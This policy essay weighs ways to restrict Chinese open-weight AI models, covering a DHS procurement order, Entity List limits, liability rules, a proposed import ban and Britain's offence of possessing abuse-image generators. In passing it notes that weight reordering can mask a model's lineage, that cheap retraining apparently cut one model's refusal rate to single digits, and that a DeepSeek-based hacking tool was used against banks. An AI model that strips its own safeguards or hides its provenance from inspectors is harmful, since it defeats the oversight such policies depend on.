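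The broadest reading of "implementation" would be unworkable because few software companies know which chatbot each programmer used last year. The narrowest would let a supplier avoid the ban by renaming the weights. The Department of Homeland Security could solve most of the problem by defining an implementation as DeepSeek's hosted service, its published weights, or any model made by altering those weights.

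### Checking one supplier

Suppose a civilian agency rents an AI assistant that answers employees' questions about pensions. The supplier says the model is its own. The agency's security officer has to find out whether the model is derived from a DeepSeek model.

She first asks the supplier in writing for the name of the base model, the hashes of the original and current files, and the names of everyone who hosts them. If the supplier bought the model from another company, that company has to answer too. Honest answers will often settle the matter. A false answer gives the agency grounds to end the contract and perhaps to sue for fraud.

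Asking an assistant which model it is won't help identify it, because models pick up false identities from their training data. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes called itself ChatGPT when it came out.

If the supplier provides the files, the officer can check the model's design, such as its number of layers, but a match doesn't prove that one model was derived from another. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on almost the same design as DeepSeek's V3, and its configuration file even names DeepSeek's architecture, but Moonshot trained its own weights. The officer therefore has to compare the weights, which usually exposes a lightly retrained derivative. A supplier could hide the resemblance by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers, but a specialist can usually match the units up again.

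If the supplier refuses to hand over the files and offers only online access, the officer can only compare the assistant's answers with those of known DeepSeek models. If 20 of 200 such suppliers use a derivative, a test that catches 80% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of the other suppliers would correctly flag 16 suppliers, wrongly flag nine and miss four. With nine of the 25 flags wrong, a flag is a good reason to demand the files but a poor one to cancel a contract.

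In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) calls these third-party products a major tracking challenge. The agency's best remedy is to require the supplier, in its next contract, to disclose the base model, give notice before changing it and let inspectors compare the weights.

### What an Entity List designation would do

The Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, but it does not ban the company's products. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, yet Americans could lawfully download its GLM-5.2 model.

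An American company may run a listed developer's free weights, retrain them and sell a product built on them. It may also publish improvements for anyone to use, because export rules generally exclude published software. It would need a licence to send chips, unpublished software or private technical help to the developer. The list itself does not forbid paying for the developer's hosted service, but an engineer who pastes confidential designs into the chatbot may be exporting technology without a licence. The government would have to use financial sanctions to prohibit payments and most other dealings.

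Designation may still discourage cautious companies, whose lawyers often avoid dealing with anyone on a government list. It also raises the developer's costs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That would delay a successor to Kimi K3 but would not affect K3 itself.

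An interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies by June 2026, but the US administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Blacklisting is a weak way to stop a dangerous model if the government can trade it away in a negotiation.

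### The debate after Kimi K3

*The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that by early July 2026 policymakers were weighing how to limit American companies' exposure to Chinese models. The question became urgent on 27 July, when Moonshot published K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model yet. Feng describes a heated argument across Silicon Valley.

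Nobody in government had proposed a simple ban on downloading. The reported options would have discouraged use indirectly, by making cloud hosts liable for breaches, putting developers on the Entity List, tightening government purchasing rules, or using the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology in American supply chains.

Commerce used those supply-chain powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. It banned sales that July and updates that September, but did not penalise people who kept the software. Antivirus software without updates soon becomes useless, so most customers had reason to switch. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so the same rule would have much less effect on it.

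The main advocates of restrictions in Congress were John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China and homeland security. Prokerala's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* reports that they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash on 31 July to ask about its use of Chinese models. They feared that cheap Chinese models would become as hard to remove as Huawei's network equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion replacing.

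The companies that had signed the open letter in favour of open weights were on the other side, as were officials who worried about stifling innovation. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry political and warned of higher costs for American businesses and consumers. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but American companies make the same argument about costs.

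By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) described the government's policy as a mix of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. The DeepSeek order, published five days later, fits that description.

The two committees published their findings on 20 November. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the federal ban. They also recommend a provenance standard and a list of the AI components in each product, which would make these bans easier to enforce. They did not find that DoorDash or the other companies they examined had broken the law. In early December, an American business could still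 legally use Kimi K3 unless a contract or industry rule prevented it.

A ban on business use would do little to stop attackers, as the committees' evidence shows. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). South Korea had kept DeepSeek off government computers since February 2025. That restriction protected the government's data from DeepSeek, but it didn't cover the computer the attacker used.

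### The cost to businesses

By the committees' count, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the largest repository over the previous year. Neither downloads nor spending is a good guide to use. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so their financial accounts would reveal little about their use of Chinese models.

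Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. Each day they handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. If an exchange takes 5,000 tokens and a summary 4,000, the models process 1.4 billion tokens a day. Switching to an American model that cost $2 more per million tokens would add about $1 million a year to Airbnb's costs. That is less than 0.01% of Airbnb's annual revenue of more than $11 billion, but it would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that used as many tokens and took in $5 million a year.

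Switching models also takes work. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Such quick switching weakens the comparison with Huawei, because engineers had to remove Huawei's equipment from thousands of towers. A company like DoorDash could tolerate a ban with a six-month transition, but the ban would be much harder on Anysphere, whose flagship Cursor model is built on a Moonshot model.

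Companies also have to find a replacement. The committees found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. A hospital that chose open weights to keep patient records on its own machines may have to accept a weaker model or send the records to a hosted one.

### Making users pay for harm

Liability applies to any organisation that uses a model in its own products or work. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

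In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026. It exempts free software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects. This works well for open-weight models because an injured person can sue, for example, a manufacturer in Lyon instead of a developer in Beijing. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume the product was defective.

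Liability makes careful companies test a model before they use it, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using the model. A company that runs a withdrawn model without hurting anyone owes no damages. Victims may also never learn that a model was involved, and a criminal gang is hard to sue because it has no insurance or address. Lawmakers could strengthen liability by presuming fault when a company causes harm with a model that a regulator has ordered withdrawn. Companies would then have a strong reason to check which models their suppliers use.

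### Senator Hawley's import ban

Just after DeepSeek's rise in January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the most sweeping American proposal, a bill to prohibit the import of AI technology developed in China. It included penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Critics pointed out that it could make downloading DeepSeek a crime.

The Senate referred the bill to a committee and is not known to have acted on it since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if passed, it would be nearly impossible to enforce. Customs officers cannot inspect encrypted downloads, and many copies of Chinese models are on American servers, so a user in Texas may get one without importing anything. Large companies would obey, because their employees could report them. But if 100,000 individuals kept copies and police searched 200 of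 their computers in a year, each person would face a 0.2% chance of discovery.

### A model that is illegal to possess

Britain has the clearest ban on possessing a kind of AI model. The offence is to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government introduced the ban in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, and Parliament passed the bill in 2026.

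The offence covers only models "made or adapted" to create abuse images, so a general image model remains legal even if someone could misuse it, but a derivative trained on abuse images is illegal. Prosecutors have to show what the file was built for, using its name, its training images, the seller's advertisement or its typical output. They don't have to trace the original developer or prove that the defendant produced a picture.

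Any possession offence has to protect people with a good reason to hold the item. British law on child abuse images has long provided defences for people who had a legitimate reason, people who did not know or suspect what they had, and people who received an image without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A developer that tests whether its AI model can produce such images may also commit a crime if the model produces one. In November 2025 the government therefore proposed letting ministers authorise developers and child-protection groups to run these tests.

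The offence is recent, and no prosecution under it is publicly known. Older laws already cover the images themselves. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for crimes that included using AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. The new offence lets police act against someone who has the tool but has deleted the images, or who sells the tool.

Police will mostly find these models during searches they carry out for other reasons, and the most committed offenders already risk longer sentences for the images than for the model. The ban is more likely to affect sellers, who have to advertise, and website operators, who can remove such models without having to consider whether a customer has a lawful use for them.

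That last advantage would disappear if a government applied the same ban to a general-purpose model such as Kimi K3, because almost everyone who has K3 uses it lawfully. A ban could instead cover only versions adapted for attacks. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already bans making or obtaining hacking tools with the intention of using them for a crime, which leaves security researchers free to work. But anyone who deleted an illegal version could keep the legal one and easily make another when they needed it. The House committees cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.
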